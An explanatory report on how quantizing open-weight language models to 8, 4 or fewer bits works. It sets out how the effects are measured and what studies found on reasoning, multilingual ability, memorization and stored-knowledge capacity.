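# Quantization and memorization in open foundation models: effects on capability, privacy and safety

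## How quantization works and how its effects are measured

Quantization compresses a neural network by storing its numbers in fewer bits. A large language model consists mainly of several billion numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Developers usually store each weight in 16 bits. An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download, run and modify. Many people who download one lack the hardware to run it at 16 bits, so they run a copy with weights rounded to 8, 4 or even fewer bits.

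Rounding slightly changes nearly every weight, and everything the model does depends on its weights, including arithmetic, translation and the refusal of harmful requests, which developers train into chat models. The weights can also hold specific passages of the training text, which is called memorization. The model can sometimes reproduce these passages word for word, which becomes a privacy problem when the passage is a customer's email. Whether rounding damages all of these equally has to be measured, and the result can vary with the rounding method and the test.

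### Weights, bits and memory

Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values. The two common 16-bit formats, fp16 and bf16, are floating-point formats. Like scientific notation, they use some bits for a number's magnitude and the others for its digits. Researchers usually call a model in one of these formats the full-precision version, although some models also exist in 32 bits.

The memory needed to store a model's weights is the number of weights multiplied by the bits used for each. Seven billion weights at 16 bits take 112 billion bits, or 14 gigabytes (GB). At exactly 4 bits, they would take 3.5 GB. Real 4-bit files are somewhat larger because they also store the numbers needed to turn the 4-bit codes back into weights. *Effective bits per weight* is the total storage, including those extra numbers, divided by the number of weights. At 4.25 effective bits, 7 billion weights take about 3.7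 GB, which fits on an 8 GB laptop graphics card with room left for the conversation in progress.

Shrinking a model's file also makes the model run faster. A typical model reads all its weights from memory for each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces, and *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) identifies that reading as the bottleneck when a model runs on a personal machine. Most 4-bit methods shrink only the stored weights. The software expands them back to 16 bits when it multiplies with them, as *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) describes, but the expansion does not restore the detail that rounding removed.

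### Rounding one block

The simplest method is round-to-nearest. It takes a block of weights, finds the largest in absolute value, and places evenly spaced levels between that value and its negative. With 4 bits, the levels can be numbered from −7 to 7. The distance between two neighbouring levels is the quantization step.

A block might contain the four weights 0.031, −0.074, 0.120 and 0.004. The largest is 0.120, so the step is 0.120 / 7, or about 0.0171. The software divides each weight by the step and rounds the result to an integer. The file stores the integers and one copy of the step, and multiplying each integer by the step gives the restored weights.

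| Original weight | Weight ÷ step | Stored integer | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | 1.81 | 2 | 0.034 | +0.003 |
| −0.074 | −4.32 | −4 | −0.069 | +0.005 |
| 0.120 | 7.00 | 7 | 0.120 | 0 |
| 0.004 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 | −0.004 |

The rounding error is at most half a step, here 0.0086, and any weight smaller than that in magnitude is rounded to zero. Rounding can also erase small changes to a weight. If further training moved the first weight from 0.031 to 0.036, the stored integer would still be 2. This matters for unlearning, which is the editing of a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not seen certain data.

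One large weight can reduce the precision of all the others in its block. If 1.2 replaces 0.120, the step grows to 0.171 and the other three weights all round to zero. Dettmers and colleagues give this as the reason for dividing a weight matrix into small blocks, each with its own scale, so that an outlier reduces precision only within its own block. Smaller blocks allow finer steps but require storing more scales.

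*Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) gives the standard approximation, in which errors are spread evenly between minus half a step and plus half a step, so their variance is the step squared divided by 12. Each extra bit roughly halves the step and so cuts the variance to about a quarter. In the example block, 5 bits would allow integers up to 15 and a step of 0.008, while 3 bits would allow integers only up to 3 and a step of 0.040. Conventions for the step differ slightly. The range from −7 to 7 uses 15 of the 16 codes that 4 bits offer, while Lin and colleagues divide the largest weight by 8 instead of 7, which gives a step of 0.015 in this block.

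### Methods that use only the weights: k-quants, NF4 and FP4

GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a free program for running language models on ordinary computers. Its older format Q4_0 divides a matrix into blocks of 32 weights and stores one scale for each block, much as in the example. Q4_1 adds an offset, so that the levels run from the block's smallest weight to its largest. A restored weight is scale × code + offset, with codes from 0 to 15. The range from −0.074 to 0.120 divides into 15 steps of 0.0129, finer than the example's 0.0171, because no levels lie below −0.074.

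The newer k-quants apply this scheme at two levels. A format such as Q4_K groups 256 weights into a super-block and splits it into eight groups of 32, each with its own scale and minimum. To save space, the format rounds these sixteen numbers to 6 bits each and keeps two 16-bit numbers per super-block for converting them back. Modular's documentation page *block_Q4_K* lists the exact fields. The last letter of a name like Q4_K_M marks a small, medium or large variant. Q4_K_M mixes two k-quant types across the model's matrices, and sensitive parts such as the normalization layers stay at higher precision. Qwen's guide *llama.cpp* explains that mixing types can greatly reduce the error while adding only slightly more bits per weight.

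K-quants can be made without a text sample, and researchers who compare methods generally treat them as made that way. But an optional llama.cpp tool runs text through the model to compute an importance matrix, a record of how strongly each part of the model responds, which then guides the rounding. llama.cpp's documentation shows the tool being used for an ordinary Q4_K_M file, so users can't tell from that name whether a file depends on a text sample.

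NF4, or 4-bit NormalFloat, spaces its levels unevenly. Trained weights cluster around zero in roughly a bell curve, so if the levels were evenly spaced, few weights would use the outermost ones. Dettmers and colleagues place the 16 levels using the quantiles of a normal distribution, the points that cut a bell curve into slices of equal probability. They compute the negative and positive halves separately, so that zero gets an exact level, and rescale the result to run from −1 to 1. This gives seven negative levels, zero, and eight positive levels. The levels on either side of zero are 0.08 to 0.09 away from it, whereas the two highest levels, 0.723 and 1, are 0.277 apart. Evenly spaced integer levels from −7 to 7, rescaled to the same range, would all be 0.143 apart.

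To quantize, the software divides each weight in a block of 64 by the block's largest absolute value, finds the nearest level, and stores that level's 4-bit code. In the four-weight block, 0.031 becomes 0.258 after division, is rounded to the level 0.246, and returns as 0.0295, an error less than half that of round-to-nearest. The weight −0.074 falls in a wide gap between levels and returns as −0.0835, an error of 0.0095, compared with 0.0054 for round-to-nearest. NF4 trades larger errors on large weights for smaller errors on small ones because small weights greatly outnumber large ones.

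Dettmers and colleagues call NF4 information-theoretically optimal for normally distributed weights, arguing that each level represents an equal share of them. Yoshida (2023), in *NF4 Isn't Information Theoretically Optimal (and that's Good)*, shows that the shares are not equal, because dividing by a block's largest weight changes the distribution by an amount that depends on the block size.

FP4 stores a floating-point number in 4 bits. The common layout uses one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the fraction, which gives the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. These too are closer together near zero. If the scale maps 0.120 to 6, the example block becomes 0.030, −0.080, 0.120 and 0. NVFP4, a variant for NVIDIA's chips, uses blocks of only 16 values, with an 8-bit scale for each block. The scale is usually set from the block's largest value, but *Search Your Block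 Floating Point Scales!* (2026) shows that a nearby scale often gives a smaller squared error, and proposes trying several.

Many experiments use NF4 and FP4 through the software library bitsandbytes. *Towards Green AI* (2026) describes the library's 8-bit mode, which works differently. It converts most weights to 8-bit integers but keeps a few columns with unusually large values in 16 bits.

### Methods that use calibration text: AWQ and GPTQ

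Calibration text is a small sample that the software runs through the full-precision model before rounding, to measure the inputs that the weights typically multiply. A weight's rounding error is multiplied by the same input as the weight, so an error of 0.004 changes the layer's output a hundred times as much when the input is usually around 10 as when it is usually around 0.1.

AWQ, short for activation-aware weight quantization, exploits this difference. Lin and colleagues first record the average magnitude of each input channel, that is, of each position in the list of numbers entering a layer. They then multiply the weights of strongly activated channels by a factor *s* greater than 1 and divide the matching inputs by *s*. Before rounding, the two operations cancel exactly. After rounding they do not, and that is the gain. The original output error is

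step × rounding remainder × input,

where the remainder averages about a quarter of a step. With scaling it becomes

new step × rounding remainder × input / *s*.

If the scaled weight does not become the largest in its group, the step stays the same and the expected error falls by a factor of *s*.

Suppose the calibration text strongly activates the input multiplied by the weight 0.004. Plain rounding sets this weight to zero. Multiplying the weight by 4 first gives 0.016, which rounds to one step, 0.0171. Dividing by 4 again gives 0.0043, so the error shrinks from 0.004 to 0.0003. Scaling can also increase error. Doubling −0.074 to −0.148 gives it the largest magnitude in the block, which increases the step from 0.0171 to 0.0211 and triples the error on the neighbouring 0.031. To balance these effects, Lin and colleagues set each channel's factor to its average activation raised to a power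 α. They try values of α between 0 (no scaling) and 1, and keep the one that changes the layer's output least on the calibration text.

Kapelinski and Kreutz write in *Not All 4-bit Quantizers Are Equal* that AWQ shifts rounding error from the channels that the calibration text uses to those it leaves idle. A model may need some of those idle channels for rare strings, such as a memorized account number, so two 4-bit copies of one model could differ in what they leak even if they score similarly on ordinary text.

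*GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) keeps the ordinary levels and is designed to make rounding errors cancel. It quantizes a model layer by layer. For a layer with weight matrix W and inputs X from the calibration text, it searches for a quantized matrix Ŵ that makes the squared difference ‖WX − ŴX‖² small. Individual weights may move some distance from their original values if that helps match the layer's output.

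GPTQ rounds one column of the weight matrix at a time, adjusting the columns it has not yet rounded to compensate for the error. For example, two weights of 0.024 might always receive equal inputs and sit in a block with a step of 0.0171. Round-to-nearest rounds both down to 0.0171, which makes their sum 0.0137 too low. GPTQ rounds the first down and adds the missing 0.0069 to the second, which becomes 0.0309 and rounds up to 0.0343. The sum is then only 0.0034 too high, although the second weight is further from its original value than it would be with round-to-nearest.

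Real inputs are only partly correlated, so the correction has to take their relations into account. For a row of weights, after rounding weight *i*, the adjustment to a later weight *j* is

δⱼ = −(wᵢ − ŵᵢ) × (H⁻¹)ⱼᵢ / (H⁻¹)ᵢᵢ,

where ŵᵢ is the rounded weight and H = 2XXᵀ is a matrix that summarizes how the inputs vary together. After each rounding, H covers only the weights that remain. An earlier method chose the best order for every row separately, which took too long on large models. Frantar and colleagues found that a fixed order serves nearly as well, and the rows can then share one set of computations. Their calibration text was 128 random web passages of 2,048 tokens each.

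Researchers disagree about how much a quantization method draws from its calibration text. Lin and colleagues argue that GPTQ can overfit the calibration sample at the expense of other text, while AWQ needs only average magnitudes. They were promoting AWQ as a rival to GPTQ, but the two algorithms do take different information from the text.

### Quantization after training and during it

Everything above describes post-training quantization, which rounds a finished model without training it further, typically within hours. Quantization-aware training includes the rounding in the training process. The model computes with rounded weights, and an optimizer adjusts the underlying high-precision weights to reduce the resulting errors. Rounding is a step function with no useful slope, so the training software substitutes an approximate one. Because the model is trained with rounding, its final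 weights suit the coarse levels. Lin and colleagues and Frantar and colleagues both set this approach aside as too computationally demanding for large models. That was a fair description of practice in 2022 and 2023, but some developers now release models natively in 4 bits.

### Counting effective bits

Two formats labeled "4-bit" can differ in size by more than half a bit per weight. The extra storage goes mostly to scales and offsets and, in mixed formats, to matrices that keep more than 4 bits per weight.

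| Format | Storage beyond the 4-bit codes | Effective bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| AWQ or GPTQ, groups of 128 | a scale and an offset per group | about 4.15 to 4.25 |
| NF4, blocks of 64 | a 32-bit scale per block | 4.5 |
| NF4 with rounded scales | an 8-bit scale per block, plus one 32-bit number per 256 blocks | 4.13 |
| NVFP4, blocks of 16 | an 8-bit scale per block | 4.5 |
| Q4_K, one super-block | 16 bytes per 256 weights | 4.5 |
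| Q4_K_M, a whole model | the same, plus matrices at more bits | 4.89 |

The spread in the first row comes from the offset, which takes 16 bits in some implementations and only a few in others. Published figures for Q4_K_M also differ. Kurt gives about 4.5 bits per weight, which matches a bare Q4_K super-block, while Kapelinski and Kreutz use 4.7. The documentation for llama.cpp's *quantize* tool lists a measured 4.89 for Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-weight model from Meta whose file shrinks from 14.96 to 4.58 gibibytes (a gibibyte is about 1.07 GB). The figure measured from a file is the better guide. When Q4_K_M and AWQ behave differently, part of the gap may reflect the extra half-bit or so per weight in Q4_K_M, and a careful experiment has to separate that from the effect of the method.

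### Measures of capability, memorization and refusal

**Perplexity** is the usual first check on a quantized model. Software runs the model on existing text and records the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. If three successive tokens had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as though the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity means better predictions. Because perplexity is an average over thousands of tokens, it can barely change when the model loses the ability to predict a handful of them, such as those in a memorized password.

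**Verbatim extraction** tests whether a model will output a training passage word for word. The tester prompts the model with the start of the passage, and the model continues it by greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. If the training data contained "The code for the north gate is 4417-QX", the prompt would stop after "is", and the test would succeed if the model produced "4417-QX". *Bits and Memories* (Sasi, 2026) uses passages of 64 tokens, prompts with the first 32, and counts a success only when all of the next 32 match. Kapelinski and Kreutz add invented records to the training data and require the model to output the first 10 characters of a secret reference number. Extraction rates from tests with different thresholds are not directly comparable.

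Exact match is a fragile measure because a single changed token fails the whole passage. If quantization gave each of 32 tokens an independent 1% chance of changing, only about 72% of the passages would still match. Real token errors are correlated, so this calculation indicates only the direction of the effect. A failed match also does not prove that the model has lost the information, because a different prompt or several random attempts could still produce a passage that failed on one early token.

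**Membership inference** has a narrower aim, which is to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. The attacker already has the record, such as a patient's note, and tests whether a hospital's training set included it. A successful attack recovers no text, but membership alone can be sensitive. Most attacks compute a score from the probabilities that the model assigns to the record's tokens, on the assumption that these are higher for text it was trained on. The simplest score is the average log-probability. Min-K% averages only the least likely tokens, often the bottom 20%, because text from the training data should not contain very improbable tokens. The likelihood ratio attack, LiRA, compares the score with those from similar models that were not trained on the record. All of these attacks need token probabilities, which many chat services do not provide, whereas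 extraction only requires sending a prompt and reading the reply.

Researchers summarize the results of membership inference attacks in two ways. The first is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. For example, if two members score −1.0 and −2.0 and two non-members score −1.5 and −3.0, the member scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

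The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate measures how well an attack does on its most confident guesses. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the tester sets the threshold so that only 10 non-members pass, a false-positive rate of 1%. If 40 members pass, the true-positive rate is 4%, four times what guessing would achieve. An attack can have an AUC near 0.5 and still identify a few people with near certainty, which only this second measure would show. Both measures depend on the choice of non-members. If the members are business emails and the non-members are encyclopedia articles, an attack can tell them apart by style alone, so the score is weak evidence of memorization.

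**Refusal rate** is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. If a model declines 92 of 100 requests for help with crimes and its quantized copy declines 85 of the same 100, the rate has fallen by 7 percentage points. Simple tests detect refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't help with that", while others have a human or a second model judge each reply. The choice of method matters particularly for heavily quantized models, because a badly damaged copy may answer with gibberish, which a phrase search counts as a failure to refuse even though it provides no help. A model that declines everything has a perfect refusal rate but is useless, so some tests add harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer.

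## Capability and stored knowledge at lower precision

### Memory and speed

Quantization reduces the memory needed for a model's weights roughly in proportion to the number of bits per weight. The Q4_K_M file of Llama-3.1-8B is 31% of the size of the 16-bit file. A running model also stores intermediate results for every token so far in the KV cache. Weight-only methods leave this cache at 16 bits, so the percentage of total memory saved falls as the input gets longer.

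The memory saved by quantization often determines whether a model can run at all. In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) tested models with up to 14 billion weights on graphics cards with 12 to 16 GB of memory. At 16 bits each, 14 billion weights alone take 28 GB, so even the baseline versions of the largest models had to be 6-bit or 8-bit files.

Storing weights in 4 bits shrinks them to roughly a quarter of their bf16 size, but the measured gain in speed is smaller. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, found that widely used software for 4-bit weights produced 1.2 to 1.4 times as many tokens per second as bf16 when serving 1 to 16 requests at once. Other work, such as attention and converting the weights back to higher precision, evidently takes a good part of the time.

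Even that gain can disappear if the quantized model generates more text. On BBH, a set of multi-step reasoning problems, the 4-billion-weight model Qwen3-4B-Thinking took 285 seconds in bf16 and 292 seconds at 4 bits. A GPTQ copy generated 28% more reasoning tokens on these problems than the original, which would cancel nearly all of a 1.3-times speedup.

Users can also use the saved memory to run a larger model. Liu, Sun and colleagues found in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) that larger quantized models gave a better trade-off between accuracy and response time than smaller models in bf16. A small loss of accuracy from quantization may therefore be worth accepting for someone who can't change their graphics card.

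### Reasoning

At 8 bits, losses are small on most tests. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) compared five Llama and Qwen models, with 7 to 72 billion weights, to quantized copies on 9,700 test examples. Each of two 8-bit methods lowered the average score by less than 1 percentage point. At least one loss was much larger, with Llama-3.1-70B dropping 11.1 points under 8-bit GPTQ on questions about whole novels.

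At 4 bits, the quantization method matters more. In the same experiments, the average loss was 1.8 points for AWQ, 2.7 for GPTQ and 6.9 for NF4. These averages combine tasks that differ widely in their sensitivity to quantization, and tasks that require long chains of reasoning are among the more sensitive. Lian and colleagues tested reasoning models on three general benchmarks and six reasoning benchmarks, including AIME25, a set of difficult competition mathematics problems.

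| Model | Format | Reasoning average | AIME25 | General average | Change in reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | bf16 | 72.5 | 76.7 | 63.7 | – |
| | 4-bit AWQ | 73.2 | 80.0 | 63.3 | +8% |
| | 4-bit GPTQ | 71.6 | 73.3 | 60.7 | +12% |
| | 3-bit AWQ | 45.7 | 20.0 | 60.3 | +276% |
| | 3-bit GPTQ | 67.1 | 63.3 | 61.0 | +49% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | bf16 | 74.8 | 86.7 | 73.0 | – |
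| | 4-bit AWQ | 74.1 | 83.3 | 71.7 | +14% |
| | 4-bit GPTQ | 74.6 | 86.7 | 73.0 | +4% |
| | 3-bit AWQ | 68.4 | 73.3 | 68.7 | +33% |
| | 3-bit GPTQ | 74.7 | 83.3 | 71.3 | +19% |

AIME25 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and the 4-bit AWQ copy's apparent improvement on it amounts to one problem. The other benchmarks used 100 questions each. The smaller model's drop at 3 bits is far too large to be chance. With 3-bit AWQ, it lost 27 points on the reasoning tests but only about 3 on the general tests, so someone who checked only the general tests would have missed most of the damage.

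Even at 4 bits, round-to-nearest lowered the smaller model's reasoning score by 11 points, but it caused no measurable loss in the larger one. Liu and colleagues, who tested models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, likewise found that 4-bit weights were nearly lossless under the best methods and 3-bit weights were risky. Performance fell up to four times as much on hard competition problems as on grade-school arithmetic, probably because a long solution gives rounding errors more chances to change a step that later steps depend on.

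The two groups disagree about whether quantized models reason at greater length. Liu and colleagues found no increase when accuracy was preserved, and longer outputs only under aggressive quantization, mainly in small models. Lian and colleagues also found increases at 4 bits, although these averaged only 4% to 14% with AWQ and GPTQ. Some of the gap may come from how each group generated text. Liu and colleagues sampled tokens at random and capped outputs at 32,768 tokens. Lian and colleagues always chose the most likely token, which makes models more prone to repeating themselves, and they found more repetition in the quantized models' reasoning. Their 3-bit AWQ version of the small model averaged 61,590 tokens per programming problem. Both sets of results support checking output length as well as accuracy before relying on a 3-bit model.

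### Long inputs and languages other than English

Quantization can also weaken retrieval from long documents. In a needle test, the tester hides a short item, such as a key and its value, in a long text and asks the model to find it. Mekala and colleagues found that losses from 4-bit quantization grew with the length of the text and averaged up to 23 points at 128,000 tokens. They suggest that small errors accumulate in the numbers that encode each token's position.

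Model size did not reliably predict how much a model lost under NF4 quantization. On a multilingual needle test, Llama-3.1-70B lost 59 points under NF4, while the similarly sized Qwen-2.5-72B gained 0.6. NF4 also did not harm the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B when results were averaged over all tasks. Some widely used software uses NF4 as its default 4-bit format, so a user could apply it to a model it harms without choosing the format.

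The multilingual test covered 26 languages. The 4-bit methods lowered English scores by between 2.1 and 4.6 points. NF4 lowered scores by 14 points on other languages with plentiful training text and by 8.4 points on languages with little, such as Swahili and Tamil. At 8 bits, no language group's score changed by more than 2 points.

The gap between languages also appears in perplexity. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026) reports that rounding Qwen2.5-3B to 3 bits multiplied its perplexity by 1.35 in English, 3.04 in Japanese, 3.49 in Korean and 4.37 in Arabic. Perplexity rose only a little more in French and Spanish than in English. The calibration text was English, which may have favoured the weights that English uses. A correction trained separately for each language recovered 70% to 83% of the loss in Arabic, Japanese, Chinese and Korean.

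Those figures suggest that quantization hurts languages in non-Latin scripts most, but the needle tests showed no consistent pattern. GPTQ hurt non-Latin scripts slightly more, while NF4 hurt Latin ones more. The experiments differ in model size, bit width and type of test, so they don't show whether script itself matters.

Automatic tests may also miss much of the damage from quantization. Singh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Marchisio and colleagues in which automatic benchmarks showed a 1.7% loss in Japanese, while human judges rating answers to realistic prompts found a 16% loss.

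### Rare facts and rare words

Mekala and colleagues tested quantized models' recall of facts about people by having them write biographies of 100 people, from the famous to the very obscure. The 4-bit methods lowered the factual score by 1.3 to 2.1 points on average. The largest drops, of up to 3.7 points, were for the most famous people rather than the most obscure. The models produced few correct facts about the obscure people even before quantization, so those scores had little room to fall.

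Much of that decline came from evasive answers. Llama-3.1-70B made no checkable claim in 29% of its biographies at full precision and in 52% under NF4. The scoring counts these as failures, although the model may still store the facts it didn't state.

A 2026 study by Wu and colleagues, which Singh and colleagues summarize, found a similar result. After compression, three models with 8 to 9 billion weights each lost a larger share of their original accuracy on popular subjects than on rare ones.

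Singh and colleagues themselves found the opposite pattern for words. They tested 27 GGUF models with 0.35 to 14 billion weights, each at several bit widths, in most cases down to Q2_K, which uses about 2.6 bits per weight. The test used 429 rare English words, such as "pusillanimous" and "recondite". In one task, the model had to write three sentences using a given word. In the other, it had to define the word in one sentence, and a program checked the definition against a list of accepted synonyms.

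In small models, quantization reduced the ability to define a word more than the ability to include it in a sentence. At Q2_K, the one-billion-weight Granite-4.0-H-1B included the word 89% of the time, against 91% at full precision, but its rate of correct definitions fell from 84% to 48%. At full precision it correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song. At Q2_K it replied that "dirge" was not a recognized English word, yet it wrote a fluent sentence about taking "a dirge through Europe".

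| Size of model | Result at Q2_K |
|---|---|
| Below 2 billion weights | Correct definitions fell by 20% to 67% of their original rate in every model that had a Q2_K file |
| 2 to 4 billion | Most models lost at most 14%; Phi-4-mini lost 43%, and Qwen2.5-3B, Phi-3 and Phi-3.5 failed both tasks almost completely |
| 7 billion and above | No model lost more than 9% |

Q4_K_M did much less damage. No model with a billion or more weights lost a significant share of its definitions at that setting, but two of the three smaller models did, losing 12.5% and 7.6%.

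The result depends on how common the words are as well as on how hard it is to write definitions. At 3 bits, the smallest Granite model lost 47% of its definitions of rare words but only 3% of its definitions of common words, and the 3% loss is small enough to be chance. Within the rare set, losses were usually largest for the rarest words.

However, the first task is a weak test of whether a model can still use a word, because the prompt supplies the word and any sentence containing it is accepted, including the one about Europe. The experiment therefore shows that small models can copy a word into fluent text after losing its definition, but not that they would choose the word unprompted.

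Different baselines may explain part of the conflict between the results for facts and those for words. The small models defined between 62% and 87% of the rare words correctly at full precision, so their scores had room to fall. The larger models in the biography test already scored close to the minimum on obscure people. Frequency may matter most for knowledge that a model only barely holds.

Perplexity would have been a poor predictor of how many definitions a model lost. Q2_K quantization raised perplexity by similar amounts in Granite-4.0-H-1B (47.6%) and Qwen2.5-7B (44.7%), but Granite lost 44% of its definitions while Qwen lost less than 4%.

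### Scaling laws and longer training

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of its training data. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar et al., 2025) adds the number of bits to this formula. It treats training with coarser weights as a reduction in the model's effective parameter count, so a low-precision model performs like a full-precision model with fewer weights.

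Research has found that post-training quantization does more damage to a model of a given size the more data it was trained on. Past some point, more training data makes the quantized copy worse even though the full-precision model keeps improving. One plausible reason is that longer training packs more detail into each weight, so rounding destroys more of it.

Longer training can make a model harder to quantize, but part of the effect may come from the learning-rate schedule, which developers can change. The learning rate sets the size of each update to the weights, and developers normally lower it toward the end of training. *Linger and Lose* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) describes a study by Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues in which the error from later quantization rose sharply once the learning rate fell, while the full-precision model's loss on unseen text kept improving. It also describes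 work by Watts and colleagues, who made models less sensitive to 4-bit rounding by shortening this final phase or by training at a higher peak rate.

### How many bits of data a weight can hold

Benchmarks show what a model can no longer do, but determining whether a 4-bit file has room for everything the original stored requires counting that information in bits. Facts are suitable for this because many of them can't be worked out from anything else. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) gives the example of an institution's founding year. Even if a model can guess the era, picking the exact year out of roughly 500 possibilities takes about 9 bits. Across 93 open-weight models, Li found that accuracy on obscure facts rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of weights.

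Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity by training small transformers on random sequences of 64 tokens. Each token was drawn from 2,048 possibilities and so carries 11 bits, which gives 64 × 11 = 704 bits per sequence. Because the sequences contain no patterns, a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them.

Morris and colleagues then calculated how many bits were needed to write down the sequence with the model's help. A token to which the model gives probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits. If a trained model gave every correct token a probability of one half, the sequence would take only 64 bits, and the model would have stored the other 640. They added up these savings over the whole dataset and repeated the experiment with larger and larger datasets. The total rose and then levelled off at a value they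 took as the model's capacity. For models trained in bf16, this was about 3.6 bits per weight.

Training in 32-bit precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, an increase of 9% for twice the storage. Most of the extra bits in a 32-bit weight therefore hold no additional training data. The models compared were trained at each precision, though, and none were rounded afterward.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, counted facts instead. They generated biographies of invented people with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender, and wrote each fact in many different ways. Because they had drawn the facts at random from lists of known length, they knew how much information each one carried. Their formula for bits per weight is

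R = [N log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + N log₂(S₀ / e^p₂)] / P,

where N is the number of people and P the number of weights. N₀ is the number of possible names, 160 million, and S₀ the number of possible combinations of facts, about 2 × 10¹⁴. The terms p₁ and p₂ are the model's loss on a person's name and on that person's facts, in natural-logarithm units.

A person's facts contribute log₂ S₀, or 47.6 bits, if the model predicts them perfectly (p₂ = 0), and 0 bits if it assigns equal probability to every combination (e^p₂ = S₀). Names contribute less because even a perfect model can't predict which person the next biography will describe. With a million people, each name contributes log₂(160), or 7.3 bits. A model that has fully learned a million people therefore stores about 55 million bits.

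Models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per weight after seeing each fact 1,000 times and about 1 bit after 100 times. Rounding the trained models to 8 bits with GPTQ left this capacity unchanged, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to about 0.7 bits per weight.

The estimates of 3.6 and 2 bits per parameter differ partly because the researchers count different information. Morris and colleagues count every token of a random string, while Allen-Zhu and Li count only names and selected facts, although their models must also learn how the sentences work.

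Paudel and Sheshappanavar applied both methods to the same models, which they had trained on invented biographies. Full-precision models with roughly 10 and 25 million weights scored 3.0 to 3.3 bits on an adapted version of the first method. Overall, the first method's results were 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as the second's, so most of the gap remains even when the models and data are the same.

Their adapted version compares the model's predictions for people in the training data with its predictions for new people. A trained model can be confidently wrong about new people, which may inflate the apparent saving. The model may also capture information about individuals that the selected facts leave out. Both explanations are plausible, and the experiments don't distinguish between them.

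### The count for a 7-billion-weight model

If a model can store 3.6 bits of training data per weight, one with 7 billion weights could store about 25 billion bits. At 4-bit precision, its weights take up 28 billion bits, not counting the scale factors. A file cannot hold more information than its length in bits, but this file is longer than the 25 billion bits the model could have stored, so its size alone does not force the model to forget anything.

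By Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate, the same model holds 14 billion bits of facts, which leaves even more room. At 3 bits per weight, the codes shrink to 21 billion bits, too few for a model filled to the higher estimate but enough for one filled to the lower. At 2 bits per weight, they total 14 billion bits, which would leave none for grammar or reasoning even by the lower estimate.

This calculation extends results from much smaller models. The random-data experiments used at most about 20 million weights, and the biography experiments at most about half a billion. Morris and colleagues also describe their figure as a lower bound, because ordinary training may not use the weights as efficiently as possible. If the true capacity were above 4 bits per weight, a model filled to capacity would have to lose some stored information when quantized to 4 bits.

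### Why rounding can lose more than the count requires

The calculation shows that some 4-bit file could hold everything the model stores, but rounding isn't designed to produce that file. Rounding takes weights trained for 16-bit precision and moves each one to a nearby level, and GPTQ's corrections preserve only each layer's outputs on the calibration text.

Suppose a model chooses between two answers by comparing two sums, each made of 1,000 weights multiplied by inputs of about 1. With the step of 0.0171 from the four-weight example, the typical rounding error is 0.0049 per weight. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the difference between the sums typically shifts by about 0.22. An answer that leads by 1 almost always stays ahead, but one that leads by 0.1 falls behind about one time in three. Knowledge that depends on many narrow leads can therefore disappear even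 though the 4-bit file is large enough to store it.

Paudel and Sheshappanavar tested this gap by comparing models rounded after training with models trained at low precision from the start. All had about 27 million weights and learned the same kind of invented biographies. The full-precision models stored about 1.7 bits per weight, as measured by Allen-Zhu and Li's method.

| Method | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
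|---|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest after training | 1.71 | 0.14 | 0 |
| AWQ after training | 1.67 | 0.12 | 0 |
| GPTQ after training | 1.67 | 0.14 | 0 |
| NF4 after training | – | 0.17 | – |
| Trained at that precision, standard schedule | 1.59 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Trained at that precision, short final phase | 1.68 | 1.23 | 0.90 |

Training the model at 4-bit precision left it with six to ten times as much measured knowledge as rounding it to 4 bits did. The 4-bit format can therefore hold at least 1.2 bits of facts per weight, so lack of space does not explain most of the knowledge lost to rounding. Changing the calibration text from biographies to random tokens made almost no difference.

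The rounded models' 0.12 to 0.17 bits is well below the 0.7 that Allen-Zhu and Li found with 4-bit GPTQ. This may be partly because Allen-Zhu and Li report the best result across many models and datasets, while Paudel and Sheshappanavar report one model size and deliberately fill it with more facts than it can hold. Neither figure should be applied directly to a large chat model, which has seen many important facts in far more than 1,000 passages and may hold them with wider leads. Larger models' good 4-bit benchmark scores suggest that they keep much more of their useful knowledge.

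### Knowledge collapse in low-precision training

Paudel and Sheshappanavar trained models of about 2 to 47 million weights at 16, 8, 4 and 3 bits, and with ternary weights, which take only three values and so hold at most 1.58 bits each. They divided each model's measured knowledge by that of a 16-bit model of the same size.

On the standard schedule, the smallest ternary models kept 36% of the 16-bit capacity and the largest only 6%. At 4 bits, the smallest kept 89% and the largest 32%, although the figure for the largest comes from a single run. Perplexity was a poor indicator of this loss. At the second-largest size, ternary training raised perplexity by a factor of only 1.6 while reducing measured knowledge by a factor of 11.

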